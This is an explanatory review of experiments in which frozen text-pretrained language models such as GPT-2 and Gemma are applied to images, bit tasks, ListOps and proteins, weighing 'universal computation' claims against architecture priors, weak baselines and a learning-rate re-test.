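# What cross-modal transfer by frozen language models shows about latent general ability

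## How a frozen language model is applied to data that is not text

Cross-modal transfer is a gain on one kind of data, or modality, that comes from training on another. Text, images, amino-acid sequences and sensor readings are all modalities. Since about 2021, researchers have taken language models trained on text, kept all or nearly all of their weights fixed, and applied them to images, proteins, control problems, tables and time series. The debate over what the results mean started with *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021), which tested the language model GPT-2 on logic, arithmetic, image and protein tasks. The models often did better than one would expect of text predictors, and some researchers took this as a sign that they had an unused capacity for general-purpose computation. Others attributed the results to the design of the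 network or to poor comparisons.

### Inside a transformer language model

A language model predicts the next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a network design from 2017. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, but it has all the parts that matter here.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model then adds, element by element, a list of the same length from a second table. This second list depends only on the token's position, and the model needs it because attention by itself does not account for order.

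The lists then pass through a stack of 12 blocks, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

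output_i = Σ w_ij · v_j, with w_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over the tokens j up to and including i. A pronoun can draw on the noun it stands for if training has produced matrices that give the pair a high score. The second part, the feedforward layer, is a small two-layer network that processes each token's list separately. A layer norm before each part rescales the 768 numbers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then stretches and shifts each by a learned amount.

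An output layer turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Freezing a weight means keeping it fixed during training. The frozen part of a model still runs, and the training signal still passes back through it, so a trainable layer in front can learn which inputs make the frozen part produce useful output. A frozen language model has been pretrained on text, and its attention and feedforward weights do not change for the new task. The small parts that researchers train around it are called the trained interface.

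The model's blocks take sequences of vectors as input, and many kinds of data besides text can be put in that form. A small image becomes a sequence of 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and a protein becomes a sequence of amino acids.

### Five ways in, from least training to most

The simplest method requires no training. A researcher writes the data as text, such as a row of temperatures separated by commas, puts a few worked examples before it, and has the model continue the text. If this works, it is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. This is the most direct evidence about fixed weights, because no other part of the system could have learned the task. It does not show how the weights came to support the task. The web contains many tables, number series and code samples, so a language model's training text already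 includes a fair amount of data that is not prose.

The next simplest method is to train a single matrix. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) took a frozen image network and a frozen 6-billion-parameter language model, GPT-J, and used captioned pictures to train only a linear map from the image network's output to GPT-J's embedding space. The mapped vectors enter GPT-J where word embeddings normally would, though they don't correspond to actual words. A linear map can rotate, stretch and drop directions, but it can't do the layered processing of a deeper network. So if GPT-J can then describe the picture, Merullo and colleagues argue, the two networks must arrange concepts in similar ways. That would be a finding about how a text model represents concepts such as squirrels and buses, but it would not show whether the model could interpret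 raw pixels, since the image network has already processed those.

Lu and colleagues used no image network. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings and the layer norms, and froze the rest. For small colour images, they trained roughly 107,000 of 124 million weights, or 0.086%. The input layer handles one token at a time and the output layer receives only the last token's list, so any comparison between two patches of a picture has to happen in the frozen attention layers. However, every block has two layer norms, and training them can scale features up or down throughout the network, which has a larger effect than the small number of trained weights suggests. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an image network with random, frozen weights worked well after only its normalisation parameters were trained. A good score with this setup may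 therefore show only that the frozen weights supply a large and varied stock of features, which random weights might also supply.

Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), keeps a pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3 such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million weights. A rank-2 update to it trains only about 49,000, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. The update still changes the model's attention, and as the rank rises LoRA approaches training the whole model. Success with LoRA therefore shows that a small change to the pretrained weights can produce a solution, but does not show whether they already contained one. Hu and colleagues also tested LoRA on language tasks, so an update this small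 may not be enough for proteins.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and uses the pretrained values only as a starting point. If the fine-tuned network outperforms one trained from random weights, then text pretraining provided a useful initialization. That result is only weak evidence about what the pretrained weights could do before fine-tuning.

### Latent ability, and what gets reused

A latent ability is one that a model's weights already support but that ordinary use or testing does not show. Elicitation is the attempt to bring it out with prompting, tools or light training. Latent generality is the broader idea that weights trained on one modality support useful processing of many others. Lu and colleagues called this "universal computation", meaning "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities". This is far weaker than universality in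 computer science, where a universal machine can run any program.

The more training it takes to produce an ability, the harder it is to justify calling that ability "latent". If a prompt alone brings out an ability, the model already had it. After full fine-tuning, nobody can say how much of the ability was there beforehand. Trained interfaces fall between these two cases and are hard to classify.

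It also matters whether the model is reusing learned computation or learned content. A model may learn from text how to copy a string, pair an opening bracket with its closing one, or find the earlier item that most resembles the current one. The same steps could work on bits or amino acids, which would be reuse of computation. A model that describes a photograph of a squirrel is drawing on content, such as what squirrels are and what people tend to write about them. Only reuse of computation would support calling the model a general engine. The GPT-2 experimenters had this kind of reuse in mind. In a blog version of their paper, also titled *Pretrained transformers as universal computation engines*, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) say they transfer "intermediate computation modules" instead of high-level embeddings.

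A network can learn computations that transfer to natural data without training on any. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two transformers from random weights. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict the bytes that the programs printed. The first was rewarded for programs that moved the second's learning further in the direction it was already going. Although neither trained on natural data, the second network's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved smoothly with more compute. It also learned to reverse strings from examples in the prompt, with almost 100% accuracy. The networks were very small (under 25 million parameters), and Cowsik and colleagues did use some text and DNA to choose their training settings. They distinguish "universal predictive structure", which many data sources share, from "contingent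 information", which is specific to one world or dataset. Their experiment shows that a transformer can acquire the universal part alone, but not that a model trained on text holds that part in a form that can be detached and reused.

*Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (Wu, Liu and Potts, 2021) tested transfer using scrambled text. Wu and colleagues consistently replaced every word in several English datasets with another, so that "history", for example, might always become "dark". They then fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained on ordinary English, on the scrambled sentences. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 91% to 84%, still above the 78% that an LSTM, an older type of network, scored on unscrambled English. The scrambling had destroyed the word meanings, so something else must have carried over.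 But when they froze BERT and trained only the final classifier, scores fell sharply on three of the tasks. This was a strict form of freezing, since the model had no trainable input layer in which to learn the word substitutions.

### Three explanations and four controls

A frozen language model's good score on a protein task has several possible explanations. Predicting text may have taught the model operations that work on any sequence, which is the general computation explanation. The score may instead come from the architecture prior, meaning what a network can do or easily learn because of its structure, regardless of pretraining. Attention compares items in a sequence, and attention with random weights may do this well enough for the task. Or the score may look good only next to a weak baseline, meaning a comparison method that is badly tuned, too small or out of date.

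All of these explanations can be partly true of the same result. Four controls help show how much of the score each one accounts for, because the explanations imply different outcomes for the controls.

| Control | If text taught general computation | If the architecture does the work | If the baselines were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights: repeat the experiment with random weights in place of the pretrained ones | Scores drop clearly | Scores barely move | Either is possible |
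| Removal: take the language model out and keep the rest of the system | Scores drop | Scores drop, then recover with a small attention layer in its place | Scores hold up or improve |
| Synthetic pretraining: pretrain on artificial sequences that carry no meaning | Scores beat random weights | Scores match random weights | Either is possible |
| A well-tuned model trained from scratch on the new task | The frozen model keeps up, above all when data is scarce | The from-scratch model wins once it has enough data | The frozen model's lead disappears |

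None of the controls is as clean as the table makes it look.

Random weights can make a network perform badly if their scale is wrong. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on artificial sequences and kept only the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix. They then drew new random weights with the same means and standard deviations and fine-tuned the resulting model on six tasks. This alone gave 39% of the benefit of pretraining on real text. A random-weights control with default settings can therefore make pretraining look more meaningful than it is. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy dropped dramatically, so the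 arrangement mattered a lot in their models.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three alternatives to the language model: removing it without a replacement, replacing it with one randomly initialised attention layer, and replacing it with one randomly initialised transformer block. They trained the replacements along with the rest of the system, so these are small models trained from scratch. This makes them a good way to test whether the language model is needed, but not what untrained attention can do. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that if the experimenter also changes the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning budget when removing the language model, the comparison no longer isolates the contribution of language pretraining.

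Pretraining on synthetic data tests whether text in particular matters. If meaningless sequences work as well as English, the model may still have learned general computation, but text isn't necessary for learning it. Wu and colleagues trained a model to copy a sequence without its repeats, so that "a a c b a b" became "a c b". This gave 65% of the benefit of text pretraining, while a short run on Wikipedia gave 77%, so text still worked better. Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving an item from a long list. The benefits of such pretraining vanished when they shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their structure. Both teams then trained all the weights, so their results are about good starting points for training and apply to frozen models only by extension.

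The from-scratch control is a fair comparison only if it is well-tuned. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. A rate that suits 100,000 trainable weights may make training fail when there are 124 million. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) re-tested the GPT-2 results. For each variant, they tried rates from one millionth to one hundredth and picked the best using data set aside for the purpose.

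### Effective data transferred

Accuracy gains are hard to compare across tasks because the significance of a five-point gain can vary greatly from one task to another. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures gains from pretraining in units of data. Its measure, effective data transferred, is how much extra training data from the new task a model without pretraining would need to match a pretrained model of the same size.

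Suppose a text-pretrained model trains on 1,000 labelled proteins and gets 70% of a test right, while the same network with a random start needs 5,000 proteins to reach 70%. The effective data transferred is 4,000 proteins, and pretraining has in effect multiplied the dataset by five. If the from-scratch model were tuned properly and needed only 1,500 proteins, the effective data transferred would fall to 500 with no change to the pretrained model, so a weak baseline can inflate this measure as easily as any other.

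Hernandez and colleagues studied transfer from English text to Python code, with full fine-tuning. A 40-million-parameter model that had 300,000 characters of Python to learn from gained the equivalent of about 1,000 times as much. Where Python was scarce, their results followed

D_T = k · (D_F)^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of fine-tuning data, N the number of parameters and k a constant. Because the exponent on D_F is well below one, the multiplier shrinks as real data accumulates. With plenty of Python it can fall below one: the smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size that had never seen English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave a small network at a starting point from which it has trouble recovering.

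## GPT-2 on logic, arithmetic and image tasks, and the re-test with tuned learning rates

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on seven tasks, the six in this table and one about proteins. None of them involved reading English.

| Task | Input | Required answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | Five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of the five again with about half its bits hidden | The complete string | 120, of 50 bits each |
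| Bit XOR | Two strings of 5 bits | For each position, 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match | 10, of one bit each |
| ListOps | A nested expression such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] | Its value, here 4 | 512 symbols |
| MNIST | A handwritten digit | Which digit it is | 64 patches |
| CIFAR-10 | A small photograph | Which of ten classes it belongs to | 64 patches |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | The same photographs in greyscale | The same | 1,024 pixels |

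ListOps and the pixel version of CIFAR-10 come from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long sequences. The pixel version is much harder than the patch version because the model receives the image as one long row of pixels and has to learn that the 33rd pixel lies directly below the first.

### The trained interface

For CIFAR-10 and the smallest GPT-2, the trained interface consists of these parts:

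| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 768 · 10 | 7,680 |
| Input layer | 16 · 768, plus 768 bias weights | 13,056 |
| Layer norms | 4 · 768 · 12 | 36,864 |
| Position embeddings | 64 · 768 | 49,152 |
| Total | | 106,752 |

The paper gives the right percentage, 0.086% of 124 million, but misprints the last two products as 36,684 and 49,512 and omits the bias weights from its formula for the input layer. It may also contain a larger error, though the argument doesn't depend on it. A 4 by 4 patch has 16 numbers only if the image is greyscale, and CIFAR-10 images are in colour. With three numbers per pixel, the total would be about 131,000, or 0.11%.

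Lu and colleagues' idea of "universal computation" was the hypothesis that attention layers trained on plentiful data, such as text, learn features that are useful for arbitrary sequences. If so, a new kind of data only needs to be translated into a form those layers can use. Lu and colleagues describe training the input layer as learning how to "query" the transformer. The interface had to be small because the less it can do by itself, the more of the score can be attributed to the frozen layers.

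### The headline result

Lu and colleagues reported these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Transformer trained from scratch | LSTM trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 60.9 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 50.1 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 38 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 by pixel | 38.6 | 42 | 11.7 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that frozen GPT-2 performs about as well as a transformer trained in full on the task. The XOR result also held for strings of 256 bits. In the XOR task, the first attention layer used position to pick out the two bits to compare. In the bit memory task, it picked out the stored string most similar to the damaged one, wherever that string was in the sequence. A model could plausibly learn to look things up by similarity from text, so bit memory seems at first to be the strongest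 evidence of general computation. Lu and colleagues found no easily interpreted attention patterns on the other tasks.

The comparison is less direct than the table makes it look. In the CIFAR-10 row, the frozen model has 36 layers, while the transformer trained from scratch has 3. Frozen GPT-2 with 12 layers scores 68.2%, below the from-scratch model's 70.3%. The from-scratch figures for ListOps and for CIFAR-10 by pixel come from the Long Range Arena paper, which also used 3 layers. Lu and colleagues chose small from-scratch models because 12-layer transformers trained that way tended to overfit or diverge on these datasets. The LSTM, an older type of network, scores higher than both transformers on MNIST and ordinary CIFAR-10.

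### How much comes from text

To find out what pretraining on text had contributed, Lu and colleagues froze several other networks and trained the same kind of interface around each. The scores are again test accuracies in per cent, and all the transformers have 12 layers.

| Frozen network | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random weights | 50.9 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 70.9 | 34.4 | 10.4 |
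| Transformer, random weights | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 |
| Transformer, random weights with GPT-2's means and spreads | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 |
| Transformer pretrained on bit memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 |
| GPT-2, pretrained on text | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained on images | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 |

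On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises by 33.8 points from the random LSTM to GPT-2. The change of architecture accounts for 27.3 of those points and pretraining on text for 6.5. The split depends somewhat on the LSTM. Lu and colleagues also built a 12-layer LSTM with two features of the transformer: position embeddings, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. It scored 43.5%, which leaves 18.2 points for the remaining difference in architecture, still almost three times the contribution of text. (The 34.4% itself needs some care. Lu and colleagues give the same four scores for a plain 3-layer LSTM and for a 12-layer one with residual connections, which looks like a copying error.)

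Lu and colleagues acknowledge this in their blog post, suggesting that attention may "already be a naturally good prior for multimodal generalization". Rohin Shah drew a similar conclusion in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. Text pretraining added only 2 to 6 points over random weights, except on bit memory, where it added 25, so much of the result could come from the architecture prior. Shah also pointed out that the experiment might have failed altogether, because attention layers trained on text could have discarded most of the information in pixels or bits, and a linear input layer could have been too weak to prevent it. That didn't happen, which is modest evidence for the general computation explanation.

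GPT-2's 25-point lead on bit memory did not depend on anything that only text could teach. About half the bits in the damaged string are visible, so a model that copies those and guesses the rest gets 75% right. The random transformer's 75.8% therefore means that it had hardly learned to look up the stored string, while GPT-2 did so perfectly. But a random transformer also gets 100% if its weights have the same mean and standard deviation, layer by layer, as GPT-2's, so the first one was only missing weights of a suitable size.

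The same control recovers 3.1 of the 4.1 points that language pretraining adds on ListOps and 5.5 of the 6.3 it adds on MNIST. On both versions of CIFAR-10, the control does worse than ordinary random weights. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change of initialisation cannot reproduce the benefits of language pretraining. This seems right for CIFAR-10, but on the other tasks the control reproduces most of the benefit.

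Pretraining on text did not always give the best results. The Vision Transformer, which was pretrained on photographs, did better than GPT-2 on both versions of CIFAR-10, as one would expect. Pretraining on bit memory, a task unrelated to language or images, came within 0.2 points of text on MNIST but barely improved on random weights on CIFAR-10. Many of these differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

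Text pretraining also sped up training compared with random frozen weights. GPT-2 needed about a fortieth as many steps on XOR, a third or a quarter as many on bit memory, ListOps and MNIST, and half as many on CIFAR-10 by pixel. It needed no fewer steps on ordinary CIFAR-10.

### What the small trained parts contribute

Lu and colleagues then added parts of the interface to the training one at a time. With only the output layer trained, GPT-2 scores 25% on CIFAR-10. Adding the layer norms raises this to 54%, the input layer to 60% and the position embeddings to 68%. The random transformer improves similarly, from 20% to 46%, 56% and 62%. The layer norms produce the largest gain in both networks.

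Text pretraining helps most when the trained interface is smallest. With only the input and output layers trained, GPT-2 gets 85% on MNIST against 28% for random weights, and 53% on CIFAR-10 against 24%. With the layer norms trained as well, the gaps shrink to 98% against 92% and 60% against 56%. A random network can apparently close most of the gap if training can rescale its features, so results with the full interface may understate the benefit of text pretraining. The size of this effect is unclear, because elsewhere the paper reports 61.5% against 55.0% on CIFAR-10 for a run that it also describes as training only the input and output layers. Perhaps that run trained the position embeddings too.

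A test on ListOps takes this further. Lu and colleagues used only the first few layers of each network and gave them a random input layer that they did not train. When they trained the output layer and the layer norms, two layers of GPT-2 were enough for 36%, while two random layers got 16%. By six layers the random network had nearly caught up, with 35% against 38%. When they trained nothing but the output layer, it never caught up:

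| Layers | GPT-2, output layer only | Random weights, output layer only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | not reported |
| 3 | 18% | not reported |
| 6 | 33% | not reported |
| 12 | 33% | 17% |
| 24 | not reported | 17% |

With the input layer and the layer norms fixed as well, training could do little to improve either the random network or GPT-2. This comparison is therefore the paper's best evidence that the pretrained weights already do some useful processing.

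The depth test is still only one experiment, and its result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. In the part-by-part test, 12-layer GPT-2 with only the output layer trained gets 15% on ListOps, slightly less than the random network's 17%. For the depth test, Lu and colleagues computed the network's features once and then fitted the output layer to them, without randomly dropping features as they otherwise did during training. That may explain the discrepancy, but a result that falls from 33% to 15% when the training procedure changes isn't firm. They also did not report the depth test for random weights with GPT-2's means and spreads, which had closed most of the gap on ListOps in an earlier test.

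### The re-test

Lu and colleagues trained all the transformers at a learning rate of 0.001 on every task but the protein one, and at that rate freezing seemed to help. When they unfroze all of GPT-2, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%, although they noted that keeping the same rate was not ideal. Unfreezing only the feedforward layers and the last attention layer instead raised accuracy to 80.0%. A learning rate too high for a fully trainable network would explain both results better than a benefit from freezing would.

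Rothermel and colleagues checked this with the sweep of learning rates described above. They ran each setting with three random seeds and also used the validation data to decide when to stop training. The code that Lu and colleagues released used no validation set. The re-test left out the bit tasks, which transformers had already solved, and the protein task, which the released code did not support.

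Rothermel and colleagues also found that the ListOps data were broken. The expressions run from 500 to 2,000 tokens, but the software cut them off at 512. It also deleted every closing bracket, because it kept only letters and digits. Without its closing brackets, [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] could mean several things, and a model can't reliably evaluate an expression if it sees only part of it. The faults came from the Long Range Arena's own code, so they weren't unique to Lu and colleagues. But all of Lu and colleagues' ListOps scores, including those in the depth test, measure how well a network guesses answers from damaged expressions. Rothermel and colleagues repaired the data and extended the model's input to 2,000 tokens.

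These are their results, as mean test accuracy in per cent with the standard error over three seeds:

| Variant | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen GPT-2 | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
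| Fully trained from GPT-2 | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

Frozen GPT-2 scores lower than a model trained from scratch on all four tasks. The gap is only 0.2 points on MNIST, where all the models score about 98%, but it is 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10 and 7.3 on CIFAR-10 by pixel. The original learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point where the accuracy of the fully trainable models collapses. A lower rate would have reversed the original ranking of frozen and fully trainable models. On ListOps, the four variants rank in a different order at each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

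The re-test also changes the estimate of how much training on text contributes to a frozen network. The advantage over random weights falls from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST, because the random network had been badly tuned, and from 6.5 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10, but it grows from 2.5 to 10.5 on CIFAR-10 by pixel. The 7.2-point advantage on the repaired ListOps can't be compared with the earlier result because the task is different. CIFAR-10 by pixel is the task where the network has to relate items far apart in a long sequence, and text gives plenty of practice at that. The larger advantage there would fit the general computation explanation, though four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

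When all the weights are trainable, starting from GPT-2 adds 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 read pixel by pixel (the figure in the paper's table; its text gives 4.8) and 0.3 on MNIST. It makes no clear difference on the other two tasks.

Freezing did not save training steps either. Frozen GPT-2 took 380,000 steps to reach its best accuracy on CIFAR-10. A transformer trained from scratch reached the same accuracy in 70,000 steps, and a fully trainable GPT-2 did so in 43,000. The frozen random network never reached it. Frozen networks did poorly partly because they can't fit the data closely. At the end of training, frozen GPT-2 classified 67.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, compared with 98.7% for the fully trainable version.

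### What survives of the original claims

With tuned learning rates, a frozen language model no longer matches a fully trained transformer, except on the bit tasks, where both get everything right. The apparent harm from training all of GPT-2 was an artefact of the learning rate. Rothermel and colleagues' title and abstract focus on these two failed claims, which are what most readers will remember.

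Frozen weights pretrained on text work better than frozen random weights on data that is not text. This claim bears most directly on latent generality, and it holds on all four re-tested tasks, with three seeds and tuned learning rates. What it means is less settled, because Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the control that gave random weights GPT-2's means and spreads. In the original experiments, that control accounted for most of the advantage on ListOps and MNIST. The case for useful computation learned from text therefore rests mainly on CIFAR-10, where the control did not help.

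The finding about architecture also holds up. With a tuned learning rate, the random transformer scores 61.8% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the original figure. However, nobody re-tuned the LSTMs, and tuning might have helped them as much as it helped the fully trained transformers.

Unfortunately, neither team varied the amount of training data. A frozen model should compare best when examples are scarce, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If both were given only 500 images, frozen GPT-2 might beat a model trained from scratch, and neither paper rules this out.

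Lu and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the re-test. The 2022 AAAI conference version of their paper does not cite it, but is more cautious than the earlier version. The abstract no longer includes the statement that frozen GPT-2 matches a fully trained transformer, and the claim that language pretraining "improves" performance is now that it "can improve" it. Lu and colleagues now explain that each accuracy comes from one seed, that their own from-scratch models used the same learning rate as the frozen ones, and that they froze the weights to study them, not to get the best scores. They also removed the table in which full fine-tuning does harm. The body of the paper still claims performance comparable to published benchmark results on all seven tasks, which is accurate but is better evidence about those benchmarks than about GPT-2. The conference's website lists the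 paper under a narrower title, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, though the PDF keeps the old one.

### Repeats with newer models

A larger model than GPT-2 might have more to transfer. The closest modern repeat is *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) by Bektursun, an independent researcher who took six of the 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, froze them and trained an interface around them. The tasks included copying bit strings, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, associative recall (producing the item that followed a given one) and Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. The scores below are errors per bit on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.5 and lower is better.

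| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random transformer | Small transformer trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.068 |
| Rule 90 | 0.252 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.164 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.38 | 0.085 |
| Bracket matching | 0.027 | not reported | 0.0011 |
| Associative recall | 0.051 | not reported | 0.43 |

The re-test of GPT-2 showed the same pattern. Frozen pretrained weights do much better than frozen random ones, but worse than a network of about 5 or 6 million weights trained on the task itself. Gemma's six layers contain 2.9 billion weights. On Rule 90, Gemma has a lower error than the small network at length 20, the longest in training, but not at longer lengths.

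Bektursun had to build the random network separately because Gemma's design makes a poor control. Gemma doesn't divide by √d in attention, so with random weights each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Such a control would have made pretraining look better than it is.

Associative recall is the exception, and Bektursun presents it as the case where the benefit of pretraining survives a fair comparison. The small transformer learned the task for sequences of 4 items but stayed near chance for sequences of 8 or more. It was tried with only two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.0003, and the GPT-2 re-test gives reason to doubt that this was enough. In another of Bektursun's experiments, a transformer of similar size reached an error of 0.051 when its training also pushed its internal activations towards Gemma's. So a small network can represent the solution but has difficulty finding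 it. Either Gemma's weights supply something that is hard to learn from the task alone, or the small transformer would also have learned the task with better tuning.

Bektursun also describes Gemma 4 as pretrained only on text, but the Google announcement cited for the model calls it "multimodal". The discrepancy matters little for bit strings, but a repeat with images would need a model that really was pretrained only on text.

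*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) compared text-pretrained and random starting weights on images, with all weights trainable. On CIFAR-10, GPT-2 reached 87.1% from pretrained weights and 86.0% from random ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, reached 89.4% and 79.7%. From random weights, Llama overfitted badly, scoring 6 points below GPT-2 despite fitting 99.3% of its training images. Much of its 9.7-point gain from pretraining may therefore come from a weak baseline, rather than from text pretraining helping larger models more.

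Luo and Shen also trained only the first few layers of GPT-2 and froze the later ones. Training five layers gave 85.5%, nearly as good as training them all, which they take as a sign that the frozen layers hold structure useful for vision. The re-test of GPT-2 suggests instead that later layers add little on CIFAR-10, because a 6-layer transformer trained from scratch scored 77.5% and a 12-layer one scored 77.8%.

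## Protein and DNA sequences

In their seventh task, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Like a sentence, it is a sequence of discrete symbols, but its rules come from chemistry and evolution.

### Remote homology detection

Homologs are proteins that descend from a common ancestor. Distant homologs can have the same shape, or fold, even when evolution has changed most of their amino acids. In remote homology detection, a model receives a protein's sequence and has to pick the right fold out of 1,195. Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, made this one of five tasks in a benchmark for protein models. They kept whole evolutionary groups out of the training data, so a model can't succeed by finding a close relative it has already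 seen.

The frozen results below are from Lu and colleagues, and the rest go back to Rao and colleagues. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Pretraining | Trained on the folds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | Interface | 6.6 |
| Vision Transformer | Photographs | Interface | 7.5 |
| Transformer | Bit memory | Interface | 7.8 |
| Transformer | None | Interface | 9.3 |
| Transformer with GPT-2's means and spreads | None | Interface | 11.0 |
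| GPT-2 | Text | Interface | 12.7 |
| Transformer | None | All weights | 9 |
| LSTM | None | All weights | 12 |
| Transformer | 31 million protein sequences | All weights | 21 |
| LSTM | 31 million protein sequences | All weights | 26 |

Frozen GPT-2 beats the transformer trained from scratch, but that transformer is a weak baseline. It scores 9%, the same as Rao and colleagues got from a plain encoding of the raw sequence with no learned features. Lu and colleagues took the baseline's score from Rao and colleagues but tuned the learning rate for their own model, which they did on no other task.

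The LSTM trained from scratch nearly matches GPT-2. The LSTM's score is reported as a whole number, so GPT-2's lead could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The learning-rate re-test did not include this task, so GPT-2's 12.7% still comes from a single training run.

Protein models do far better than either. Pretraining on proteins adds 12 points to a transformer and 14 to an LSTM, while pretraining on text improves on a frozen random network by 3.4. Giving the random weights the same means and spreads as GPT-2's produces half of that 3.4-point gain. DeepSF, a specialised program that also compares each protein with related sequences, gets 41%.

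The trained interface is also much larger here than on the image tasks. An output layer for 1,195 folds has about 918,000 weights, and position embeddings for sequences of up to 1,024 amino acids add 786,000. The total is about 1.8 million, some 16 times as many as for CIFAR-10. GPT-2's lead depends on which of these parts are trainable:

| Trained parts | GPT-2 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 2% | 2% |
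| Output and input layers | 8% | 2% |
| Output layer and layer norms | 9% | 9% |
| Output and input layers, layer norms | 10% | 9% |
| All of these and position embeddings | 13% | 9% |

As on MNIST, training the layer norms closes most of the gap between GPT-2 and the random network. Here, though, adding new position embeddings widens the gap again, and it isn't clear why they help GPT-2 but not the random network.

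### Do proteins have a grammar?

The Vision Transformer was the best frozen network on photographs but did worse than random weights on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that transfer from text to proteins may be more natural because proteins, like language, are made of discrete units with a "grammar".

If so, text should help more than other kinds of pretraining, and it is the only one of the three that beats random weights. But the other two were photographs and random bits, and neither has anything like a grammar. Pretraining on nested brackets or computer code would be a better comparison, since it could separate the effect of English from that of structured sequences in general. The Vision Transformer also differs from GPT-2 in more than its training data, because its tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. And GPT-2 needed about as many training steps as the random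 network, whereas on most other tasks it needed fewer.

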